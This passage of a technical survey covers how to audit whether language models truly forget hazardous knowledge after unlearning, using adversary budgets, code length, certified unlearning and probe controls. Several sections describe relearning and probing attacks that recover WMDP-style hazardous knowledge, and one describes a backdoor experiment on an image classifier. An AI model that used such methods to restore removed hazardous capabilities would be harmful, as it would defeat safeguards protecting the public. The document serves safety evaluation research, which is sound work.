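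An attack that uses as much compute as training a new model provides little evidence about what unlearning left behind. Compute can be counted in arithmetic operations, and training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND of them. Deeb and Roger mainly used a model with 8 billion parameters and gave the attacker 628 facts. If each fact takes 100 tokens, one training pass through them takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3, takes about 7 × 10²³, or 240 million times as many.

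Data means the facts and texts the adversary holds, including any that overlap with the held-out facts. If the adversary fine-tunes the model on the held-out facts, the model may score highly afterwards only because it has learned them again.

The baseline depends on what the adversary already knows. A novice facing four options begins with 2 bits of uncertainty. An expert who can already rule out two of them begins with 1 bit, so the model can supply at most 1 bit. The same model therefore provides less measured information to the expert, although the expert may be the more dangerous user. Knowledge of the test also matters, because always choosing the longest option on the WMDP biology questions gives about 0.15 bits per question without a model.

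### Bits against budget

With the adversary described this way, an unlearned model's grade is a curve of K(θ, b) against the budget b. If the answer letters are evenly spread, the curve never falls as b grows. Because resources have several dimensions, a researcher would draw one curve for each kind of access, or fix the data and vary the compute.

Existing results give only isolated points on the curve of usable information against adversary budget. For the RMU model that Feng and colleagues cite, the WMDP biology score corresponds to 0.01 bits per question under prompting and 0.45 bits after fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set, compared with 0.50 for the original model. Almost all of the rise happens at a tiny budget. A model with the same score under prompting would be much safer to publish if its curve stayed flat until the budget was thousands of times larger. No study appears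 to have plotted such a curve in bits for an unlearned model.

Yan and colleagues express a similar idea as one number, the relearn margin, which is the smallest change to the weights that makes an attack succeed. A margin is easier to train for than a whole curve, but it measures distance, and a small change may be harder to find than a large one.

The curve also needs a baseline, because a model that was never trained on the forget set can still score above zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a probe can pick out a forgotten class of images even in a retrained model, because the class resembles others the model was trained on. They train several models from scratch without the forgotten data, using different random seeds, and measure how far an unlearned model's probe score lies from the average score of these models. The equivalent here is K(θ_u, b) − K(θ_r, b), where θ_u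 is the unlearned model and θ_r the retain model. An adversary with enough textbooks could teach the facts to either model, so both curves rise at large budgets, and only the gap between them measures the knowledge that unlearning failed to remove.

Retain models are rare for the hazardous knowledge that a large model learns in its original training. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained come closest, but they can serve as a baseline only for models trained in the same way.

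### What a failed attack leaves open

V-information depends on the best predictor in the family, but an experiment finds only a good one. Suppose each answer carries 2 bits and an attack on the unlearned model brings the loss on held-out questions down to 1.2 bits. Apart from sampling error, the adversary can recover at least 0.8 bits per question. A better attack with the same budget might recover more. If the attack had failed, the recoverable knowledge could still be anywhere from 0 to 2 bits per question. Testing adversaries therefore gives only a lower bound on what can be recovered, however many attacks fail.

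Subtracting the baseline from the unlearned model's result doesn't give a lower bound, even when both are lower bounds. If the researcher attacks the retain model poorly, its curve comes out too low and the gap too large. Independent facts solve this problem because an attack can't extract them from the retain model if they are in neither its training data nor the attacker's own facts. The retain model's true value is then zero, and everything an attack recovers from the unlearned model counts. Deeb and Roger built one of their datasets from randomly generated names and birth years for this reason. With real biology questions, the baseline remains an estimate because a model can work out some of the answers from general knowledge.

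### Code length for knowledge in the weights

The split into T and V uses each fact for only one purpose in each experiment. Prequential coding uses each fact for both. A model predicts the answer to the first question and incurs its log loss, then trains on that answer, predicts the second, and so on. The total is

L(θ₀) = Σ −log₂ p_{i−1}(y_i | x_i)

where θ₀ is the starting weights and p_{i−1} is the model after training on the first i − 1 answers. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe the total as the length of a message. Alice wants to send Bob the answers, and both have the questions and identical copies of the model. She encodes each answer using the model's current prediction, which takes few bits if the model expects it, and both then train their copies in the same way. She never has to send the weights.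 *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used this code on the labels of a standard collection of handwritten digits and shrank them to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original size.

For unlearning, the quantity of interest would be L(θ_r) − L(θ_u), the bits that Alice saves by starting from the unlearned model instead of the retain model. For example, with 1,000 independent four-option questions, the retain model cannot predict any answer from the others, so its code takes about 2,000 bits. If unlearning removed the facts, the unlearned model's code also takes about 2,000 bits. If unlearning only hid the facts, the loss might fall steadily from 2 bits per question to 0.5 over the first 100 questions and then stay there. The code would then take 125 bits for those questions and 450 for the rest, or 575 in all. The saving of 1,425 bits reflects both how much knowledge came back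 and how quickly.

Donoway and colleagues developed excess description length to tell whether fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. It is the total code length minus the number of bits the final model would need to encode the same number of new examples. For the hidden facts above it is 575 − 500 = 75 bits, and for the retain model it is about zero, because learning one arbitrary answer doesn't help with the next. Both values are small because neither model learns much that applies to new questions. The total code length separates the two models far better.

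Morris and colleagues come closest to this comparison in published work. They define a model's unintended memorisation of a text as the number of bits it saves in encoding the text compared with a reference model. The reference model accounts for general ability. For example, a model that can do arithmetic needs few bits to encode the value of 2¹⁰⁰, whether or not it has seen that sum. Using random strings, they estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If this holds for a model with 7 billion parameters, the 2,600 bits needed to store the answers to 1,300 four-option questions would take up about a ten-millionth of its capacity.

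He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, study models that lose old abilities as they learn new ones, and define forgetting as the increase in the code length of old data when the weights change. Both definitions use the model's current probabilities, with no further training. Under either, scrambling activations with RMU would count as forgetting, even if fine-tuning on five samples brought the answers back. Comparing an unlearned model with a retain model by their total loss during learning appears to be new.

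The result would still depend on the adversary, which here is a training procedure. Donoway and colleagues show that the code length changes with the learning rate and other settings, and it also changes with the order of the examples. Deeb and Roger object to measuring how fast a model relearns because there is usually no baseline for how fast is too fast, and because some methods make a model hard to fine-tune without removing any knowledge. The retain model provides the baseline, but the second objection remains, because a model that resists training could have a longer code than the retain model and still contain every fact.

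### Indistinguishability from a retrained model

An upper bound requires a proof that covers every adversary, and the main definitions of certified unlearning offer one. An unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. U is the unlearned model and R is a reference model produced from the retain set alone, usually by retraining. Both are random because training is random. If ε and δ are zero, no test can tell the two apart.

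Such a certificate would also limit the bits in Deeb and Roger's definition. Suppose δ is zero and the fact appears only in the forget set. Then, whatever the answer is, the distribution of the unlearned weights is within a factor of e^ε of a distribution that does not depend on the answer, so I(U(θ); Y) is at most 1.44ε bits. With ε = 0.1, the weights contain at most roughly 0.14 bits of information about the whole forget set, however skilled the adversary is.

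Few unlearning methods are certified, and most that are require simpler loss functions than deep networks have. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested certified and uncertified methods with an auditor that computes a lower bound on ε. The bound was very small for the certified methods, consistent with their guarantees. For uncertified methods, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, it often exceeded 50 to 60. At ε = 50, the limit would be 72 bits, far more than any one answer contains. Because the auditor computes only a lower bound, a high result can refute a claimed guarantee, but a low result can't prove one.

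*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) weakens the requirement to cover only adversaries with limited computation, much as V-information weakens mutual information. It shows that no deterministic unlearning method can meet even this weaker requirement, because an adversary with the original model and the forget set could rerun the method and check for an exact match. The paper also proves that meeting the requirement with differential privacy, which protects data by adding calibrated noise, ruins the model's usefulness.

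Comparison with a retrained model has a more basic difficulty. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training on two different datasets can produce the same weights. A developer could therefore leave the model unchanged and truthfully say that training without the deleted data could have produced it. They conclude that only a procedure can count as unlearning, and that inspecting the final weights cannot show whether it took place. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, add that two datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different models once the same examples are removed. An unlearning method that uses only the trained model and those examples has no way to determine which model to produce. Large models raise a similar problem because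 developers train them in stages. According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the order of the stages affects the outcome of methods that use only the forget set, so no such method can match retraining in general if it ignores that order.

For hazardous knowledge, a retrained model can also be the wrong baseline. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier, so that a small trigger in an image made the model give a wrong label. They then assumed that the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned training images. Retraining without those images left the attack working 76% to 100% of the time, because the remaining 90% were enough to teach the model the backdoor. Editing one layer cut this to between 1.5% and 7.8%, though earlier layers still held the trigger and one to ten training steps restored the backdoor. An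 unlearning method that made the model indistinguishable from the retrained one would have kept the backdoor. It would also keep a dangerous fact that appears in the retain set.

Finally, two models that agree on the forget set can differ on inputs close to it. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) made small changes to forgotten images and compared how often unlearned and retrained classifiers still recognised them. They define residual knowledge as the unlearned model's recognition rate divided by the retrained model's. With changes too small for a person to notice, this ratio was above 1 for over 7% of the forgotten images in one standard dataset, meaning that the unlearned model recognised them more often.

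Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement of this kind is inevitable even for certified methods, but the guarantee is weak. The proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and the probability it guarantees shrinks with δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that probability is at most about 1 in 30,000. Their experiments are stronger evidence that agreement depends on the test. One method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, produced a model that came within 2.7 percentage points of the retrained model on average across four standard measures. But that model relearned the forgotten images in a single pass through the data, while the retrained model needed about 17.

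## Is the knowledge in the model or in the probe?

When a probe predicts correct answers from an unlearned model's activations, the model may have kept the knowledge, or the probe may have learned it from its own training examples. This problem first arose in research on how language models represent grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed the best-known remedy.

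### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector reflecting its context. Their probes used this vector to predict which of 45 parts of speech the word was, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

The control task uses the same vectors, but the researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and keeps that label for every occurrence of the word. If "cat" is assigned the label for adverbs, every "cat" counts as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

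The control is informative because words recur. A probe that has memorised the label of "cat" labels it correctly whenever it appears in the test sentences. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
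| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The probes hardly differ in accuracy on the real task, but those with hidden layers of 1,000 units learned the random labels almost as well as the grammar. Their 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the probe with one hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of both multilayer probes.

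On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, but its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang acknowledged that a researcher might still prefer the more accurate probe here, because the simple one misses some information about sentence structure.

### The case for the strongest probe

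Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to how control tasks are built. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives each word the same label everywhere. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language involves a lot of it.

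They proposed to treat probing as an estimate of mutual information. If Z is the activations, Y the label and L the probe's average log loss, then

I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) − L

A probe's estimate of the mutual information falls short of the true value by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. A better probe has a smaller shortfall, so researchers should use the best one they can train, however complex. Instead of a control task, Pimentel and colleagues use a control function c, which removes some of the information in the activations Z, for example everything except the word's identity. The gain, I(Z; Y) − I(c(Z); Y), is the information about the label Y that the removed part contributes.

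They tried this on BERT, a language model from Google, in eleven languages. English parts of speech have an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of this uncertainty, and a probe on word vectors without context left 0.39, so the estimated gain was 0.16 bits. In six of the languages the estimate was at or below zero, reaching −0.13 bits in Turkish, although the true gain can't be negative. Each estimate is the difference between the results of two imperfect probes, whose errors may not cancel.

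Pimentel and colleagues themselves pointed out a further drawback of mutual information. BERT's activations determine the sentence they came from, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. We would therefore learn something about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. Probing for facts has the same problem, because the text of a question determines its right answer, and an all-powerful probe would not need the model. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, conclude that mutual information is the wrong goal and measure V-information instead.

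Selectivity and gain are closer than this dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows analytically that the two measures have very similar errors when both use log loss, and should favour similar probes. The choice between accuracy and log loss matters a good deal. Across probes for English, selectivity measured by accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with gain measured by log loss, and only 0.13 with selectivity measured by log loss.

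### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard the labels are to learn as well as how accurately a probe predicts them. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to convey the probe. One version of the code sends the probe's weights explicitly, with less precision for weights that matter less. The other is the prequential code described earlier, in which sender and receiver train the same probe as the labels arrive. The two versions gave similar results.

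Voita and Titov repeated the experiment on ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers. The code lengths below are for the version that sends the weights.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Code length in thousands of bits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

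On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took 64% more bits because they follow no rule and the probe has to store them word by word. The training method also removes units that a probe does not need. On the first contextual layer, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the two hidden layers for grammar labels, and 272 and 260 for random labels. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but code length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

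Code length also has a weakness, because it depends on the number of examples. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that a larger dataset can reverse a ranking. In its example, the label is whether the number of ones at certain fixed positions in a long binary string is odd or even. One representation contains the label itself with occasional errors, and the other contains the raw string. With few examples, the noisy label gives better predictions and a shorter code. Once there are clearly more examples than digits in the string, a probe can solve for the positions exactly, and the raw string does better. An audit with 100 questions could therefore rank two unlearned models in the opposite order from an audit with 10,000.

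Whitney and colleagues suggest choosing a target loss, then either counting the examples a probe needs to reach it or adding up the probe's excess loss along the way. The count suits unlearning well because it is the number of facts an attacker must already know to extract the others from the model with, say, 1 bit of remaining uncertainty each.

### Control accuracy depends on the model too

Control tasks rest on the assumption that accuracy on random labels measures only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A multilayer probe got 69.6% of the control labels right on the trained model and 45.7% on the random copy. A linear probe got 48.8% and 35.8%. The probes and the task were the same, so the difference came from the activations. A probe has to recognise a word before it can recall the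 word's label, and some activations make words easier to recognise than others. Hewitt and Liang had suspected this after finding that selectivity rose from 26.0 on ELMo's first layer to 31.4 on its second, although accuracy fell slightly.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan also compared these probes with a method that has no separate classifier. It trains vectors placed in front of the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech. This method had the worst selectivity of the three, at 19.8 against 24.4 and 40.8. However, it learned the least on its own when tested on the copy with random weights. There it scored 13.1% on real parts of speech, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common one, while the multilayer probe reached 47.9%.

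Unlearning methods such as RMU deliberately scramble activations, which may lower accuracy on the control task as well as on the real one. So a change in selectivity, or the lack of one, does not show whether the model lost knowledge.

### Why shuffled labels are a weak control for facts

Audits of unlearned models usually train a probe on some questions and test it on others, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* and *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* both do. The obvious way to copy the control task is to give each question a random answer letter. But each question now appears only once, in training or in testing. The random letter of a test question is independent of everything the probe has seen. If the probe chooses letter k with probability q(k), its chance of being right is

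Σ q(k) × 1/4 = 1/4

whatever the values of q. A linear probe and a lookup table with a billion entries both score 25%. Selectivity is then just accuracy minus 25 points, which the researcher could have worked out without running the control.

The detail that made the original task informative is missing from some later accounts. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes control tasks only as random labels on inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) applies such a control to V\*Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, by giving each question a fixed random letter. It tests the probes by five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the questions in turn. At one position in the network, selectivity was above 25 points for all five models, and the paper concludes that the result is not an artefact of the probe. If no question appears in more than one fold,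 even the most powerful probe would have passed this test. Measured by log loss, the probes for three of the five models did worse than matching the frequencies of the letters, so the estimated information was zero.

Shuffled labels can still help detect leakage. If a control probe trained on them beats chance on new questions, some information has leaked from the training data to the test data, perhaps through duplicates. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports no sign of such leakage. On a task with a 50% baseline, its control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while real probes scored close to 100%.

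In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read from a model's activations how often a letter occurs in a word. No word appeared in both training and testing, so a probe that only memorised words would score at chance. They left out the control task for this reason.

Separating the facts does not stop a probe from learning a general rule, such as that the longest option tends to be right, as in the WMDP biology questions. The probe may also combine general knowledge that the unlearned model was meant to keep. Shuffling the answers breaks both patterns, so the control probe scores 25% whether or not the real probe used them.

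### Controls suited to facts

The most direct control is to train the same probe on a retain model. The probe can still draw on the same general knowledge and learn the same tricks from the questions, but the model lacks the unlearned facts. Researchers can also use a retain model to check an assumption behind Deeb and Roger's test, that the attacker's facts do not help with the held-out ones.

An untrained network is a baseline that takes less compute. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) used one in a study of small models that follow a chain of links, and its probes stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance on the untrained network. This baseline is too low for hazardous facts, because an untrained network lacks general knowledge as well as the hazardous facts. Since control accuracy depends on the activations, the researcher should also train a fresh probe on each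 model, with equal care.

A second predictor, trained on the same examples as the probe but given only the question and its options, can show how much the wording reveals. Subtracting its score from the probe's can understate what the activations add. Suppose the wording reveals half of the answers and the activations reveal only the other half. The two scores are then equal and their difference is zero. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by comparing two probes. One receives a baseline and the activations, and the other receives the baseline and a vector of zeros. With the text as the baseline, the difference in log loss between the probes estimates the conditional V-information defined earlier. In their test on ELMo's second layer, simple subtraction gave 0.16 bits about parts of speech and their method gave 0.20.

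The text-only predictor must not already contain the facts being tested. A large pretrained model would answer many hazardous questions from what it learned in pretraining, and the researcher would then subtract the knowledge the audit is meant to measure. A predictor based on word counts or a small network trained from scratch is safer.

To test memorising, the researcher has to make the same items appear again in both training and test. Each fact can appear in several paraphrases that share one arbitrary answer. The probe trains on some paraphrases and is scored on the others, so it can succeed by recognising the fact and recalling its label, as it could with "cat". The recurring item can also be a pair or triple of words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) attach arbitrary values to such pairs and triples when they probe for statistics of word sequences in *Geometrically Disentangling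 Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*.

The paraphrase control also helps to interpret a low score on the real answers. If the probe recognises the facts in new wordings, it can at least read the activations. If it doesn't, unlearning may have scrambled the activations, and the low score is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

When the same answers recur across questions, such as a year or a family of viruses, a probe might score well by learning which answers are common for each topic. A control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could reveal this. The paper's probes predict success from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning, and the control shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that success is more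 common at some positions, but it can't learn anything about individual cases. For facts, the researcher would shuffle answers only among questions on the same topic.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 1,000 facts that a model was supposed to unlearn, and a four-option question about each, in several wordings. The researcher trains two probes, one linear and one large, on 500 of the facts. "New facts" are the other 500, and "new wordings" are unseen paraphrases of the training questions.

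| Test | Linear probe | Large probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model, real answers, new facts | 34% | 58% |
| Unlearned model, shuffled answers, new facts | 25% | 25% |
| Retain model, real answers, new facts | 31% | 38% |
| Question text only, real answers, new facts | 30% | 36% |
| Unlearned model, real answers, new wordings | 52% | 93% |
| Unlearned model, arbitrary answers, new wordings | 42% | 90% |

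With shuffled answers as the control, the large probe has a selectivity of 33 points. But the same probe scores 13 points above chance on the retain model, which never saw the facts, and the text-only result suggests that most of this comes from the wording of the questions. With the retain model as the control, the evidence of residual knowledge falls to 20 points. By the conversion given earlier, the probe's 58% accuracy on the unlearned model corresponds to 0.35 bits per question and its 38% accuracy on the retain model to 0.06, a difference of 0.29 bits.

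For the linear probe, the gap between the two models is 3 points. With 500 test questions, the standard error of that gap is also about 3 points, so an audit that used only this probe would have found nothing.

The new wordings allow a proper version of Hewitt and Liang's selectivity because facts recur in them. Selectivity is 10 points for the linear probe and 3 for the large one. A researcher who chose probes by selectivity would therefore keep the linear probe and discard the large one, which found the knowledge.

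### Simple probes and strong adversaries

The example shows that two purposes call for different probes. Linguists use probes to learn whether a model arranges grammar in a simple form that its later layers could use. A weak probe is good for this, because its success is hard to explain without such a form. An attacker does not care whether the form is simple, so a safety audit needs the strongest probe the attacker could train, and a weaker one gives false reassurance. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports that RMU withstands linear probes but leaks knowledge to a probe that generates whole answers.

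Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best available probe suits an audit better than it suits linguistics, as long as the probe is limited to the attacker's resources. Hewitt and colleagues say that the predictive family should be chosen for reasons outside the theory, and the attacker's access, data and compute are such reasons. The auditor then uses the controls to measure the baseline and does not use selectivity to choose the probe.

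In practice, a larger probe does not always extract more information, even though its family contains better predictors. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe*, a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525 and a linear one scored 0.560. An audit therefore has to search for a good probe. For each of their estimates, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with different settings, chose the one with the lowest log loss on validation data, and scored it on separate test data. An audit can run the same search on the unlearned model and the retain model, using different facts to train, choose and test the probes. Without that separation, the best of 50 probes may have scored highest by chance.

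## Trained probes applied to unlearned models

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 forget Harry Potter by fine-tuning it on text in which generic words replaced the names and terms particular to the books. They rated how much familiarity with the books the model's continuations showed, and the rating fell by 77%. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, looked for the knowledge in the model's activations. They used GPT-4 to generate 1,239 trivia questions with two options each, and trained a linear probe at every layer to pick the right one. The probes did as well on the unlearned model as on the original when the wrong options were easy to rule out, with a small gap between the models when the wrong options were plausible. In both cases the probes were more accurate than the original model's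 own answers.

The unlearned model could still answer trivia when asked, and did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions. The probes therefore confirmed that it had kept the knowledge, but direct questions were enough to show this. Lynch and colleagues also had no retain model, meaning one trained without the books. A probe can learn that the option less related to wizards tends to be wrong, and a retain model would have shown how accurate a probe could be using that cue alone.

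### The Information Difference Index

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) build the measure in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* around a retrained model. They use image classifiers, which are quick to retrain. Retraining on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, takes about two and a half hours.

The first experiment shows how easily a model can pass the usual tests of unlearning. Every layer of a classifier except the last was frozen, and the last was trained to copy the original's outputs with the forgotten class ruled out. This took six seconds. The resulting model came closer to the retrained model than five published methods did on a membership test, and it came second on a comparison of output probabilities. Yet its activations before the last layer were identical to the original's.

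The Information Difference Index (IDI) measures what the activations reveal about membership in the forget set. Let Y be 1 for a picture in the forget set and 0 for any other. Let I_o, I_u and I_r be the information about Y in the activations of the original, unlearned and retrained models, each summed over several layers. Then

IDI = (I_u − I_r) / (I_o − I_r)

The index is 0 if the unlearned model's activations reveal as much as the retrained model's, and 1 if they reveal as much as the original's. A negative value means they reveal less than the retrained model's, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning.

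One method estimates the information at a layer by freezing the network up to that layer, resetting the later layers to random weights, and training them to match each picture with its label. The retrained layers act as a large probe, and their training objective, InfoNCE, gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

When one CIFAR-10 class is forgotten, the classifier with only its last layer changed scores 1. SALUN, which updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set, scores 0.936. Training on random labels scores 0.830, and gradient ascent scores 0.334. COLA, Jeon and colleagues' own method, scores 0.010. It pulls the images of each retained class into a tight cluster, so the forgotten class has no region of its own.

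A simpler experiment supports this ranking. Jeon and colleagues froze each network, replaced its last layer with a new one, and trained that layer on 2% of the original data, including some pictures of the forgotten class. On test pictures of that class, the retrained model reached at most 41% accuracy, while SALUN and random-label training both exceeded 82%. A new last layer can reach 41% by learning from the examples using general visual features, so the unlearned networks' additional accuracy must come from what they kept.

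The ranking changes when the forget set is a random sample of pictures from all ten classes. The index for gradient ascent rises from 0.334 to 0.924, and the index for random-label training falls from 0.830 to 0.084. A method that scores well on one kind of forget set may therefore score poorly on another.

Subtracting the retrained model's information is essential here because a retrained model's activations can still reveal the forgotten class, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found. On a retrained CIFAR-10 model, an attack using activations identified images of that class with about 95% success.

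The index is a ratio, so it doesn't measure information in bits. The sums in the ratio don't measure an amount of information either, because anything a later layer carries about membership was also in the earlier layers, and the sums count it repeatedly.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, by Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), applies a similar measurement to language models and reports it in bits. The target Y is again membership in the forget set. B denotes the original (base) model's activations on a text, and U denotes the unlearned model's activations on the same text.

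Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, splits the information that B and U together carry about Y into four parts. It shows how much of that information B and U share, which measuring each one separately does not. For example, if each carries half a bit about membership, that information may cover the same texts or different ones.

Redundant information is available from either B or U alone. Unique information is available from only one of them, so each source has its own unique part. Synergistic information is available only from both together. Suppose two people each toss a coin and Y is whether the coins match. Either coin alone reveals nothing about Y, but together they determine it, so the full bit of information about Y is synergistic.

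The parts add up as follows:

I(Y; B, U) = unique to B + unique to U + redundant + synergistic

I(Y; B) = unique to B + redundant

I(Y; U) = unique to U + redundant

The three equations have four unknowns, so one part must be defined separately, and Goel and colleagues choose the redundant part. They call it residual knowledge, because the original model had it and the unlearned model still has it. They call the part unique to the original model unlearned knowledge. If the original activations carry 0.9 bits about membership and the two models share 0.2 bits, unlearning removed 0.7 bits.

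### Two probes that have to agree

To estimate the redundant part, Goel and colleagues use a method from Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant Information Neural Estimation*. It trains two probes together. One, f₁, reads the original model's activations, and the other, f₂, reads the unlearned model's. Each gives a probability that the text belongs to the forget set. The method looks for the pair with the lowest average log loss, on the condition that both give the same probability for every text:

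L = min ½ [loss of f₁ on B + loss of f₂ on U], with f₁(B) = f₂(U)

redundant information = H(Y) − L

If the unlearned model's activations contain no information about membership, f₂ can do no better than give every text the same probability. Since f₁'s predictions have to match f₂'s, f₁ must do the same, however much information the original model's activations contain. The loss is then H(Y) and the redundant information is zero. If both models' activations identify the forget set, both probes can predict membership correctly and their predictions will still match.

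The probes come from a chosen family, so they measure a form of V-information. Kleinman and colleagues mostly used deep networks, while the audit uses logistic regression, a linear probe, on the last hidden layer.

Ordinary training cannot force the probes to agree exactly, so Kleinman and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, equal to β times the average disagreement between the probes. They raise β slowly during training, ending at 50 in most of their experiments. If β is too high at the start, both probes may settle on the same constant output, in which case they agree perfectly but extract no information.

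The method was checked on small puzzles with known answers. In one, two sources each have one bit of their own and share nothing, and the method estimated 0.006 bits of shared information. In another, the sources share exactly one bit, and the estimate was 0.977 bits.

### The results on TOFU

Goel and colleagues applied the audit to TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, using five unlearning methods on Llama (8 billion parameters), Gemma (9 billion) and Qwen (7 billion). The table gives their results in bits. Each total is the sum of unlearned and residual knowledge.

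| Method | Unlearned, Llama | Residual, Llama | Total, Llama | Total, Gemma | Total, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The methods rank in the same order by residual knowledge on all three models. Gradient ascent leaves 0.39 to 0.45 bits, RMU leaves 0.07 to 0.09, and retraining without the forget set leaves 0.002 or 0.003. On Llama, SimNPO and RMU score almost the same on TOFU's measure of forgetting, 0.73 and 0.72, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual knowledge.

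These amounts are easier to judge as accuracies. If members and non-members are equally common, a predictor that is right with probability p and equally confident in every prediction obtains 1 − h(p) bits. Gradient ascent's 0.41 bits corresponds to an accuracy of 86%, RMU's 0.08 to about 66%, and the retrained model's 0.002 to 53%.

The number of bits also depends on the mix of texts the auditor includes. TOFU's largest forget set covers a tenth of the authors. If a tenth of the sample comes from the forget set, membership has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and no model could reveal more than that. Reaching 0.93 bits is possible only if forget-set texts make up at least about a third of the sample.

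The retrained model is the best evidence that the audit measures what a model knows rather than what the probe has memorised. GPT-4 wrote all the biographies in the same way, so little in a question besides the author's name shows whether that author was forgotten. A probe could still memorise names if the same authors appeared in its training and test questions, as Hewitt and Liang's probes memorised a label for "cat". But a probe that had done this would have done well on the retrained model too, and the audit found only 0.002 bits there, so the probe probably did not memorise names.

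Few datasets have members and non-members so well matched. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained simple classifiers to guess from the text alone whether it was in a model's training data. On eight published datasets, these classifiers did better than the best reported attacks that used the model. For a set of book excerpts, a classifier using only word counts ranked a random member above a random non-member 91.4% of the time. The figure was still 80.3% when no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test excerpts. TOFU was not among the eight datasets.

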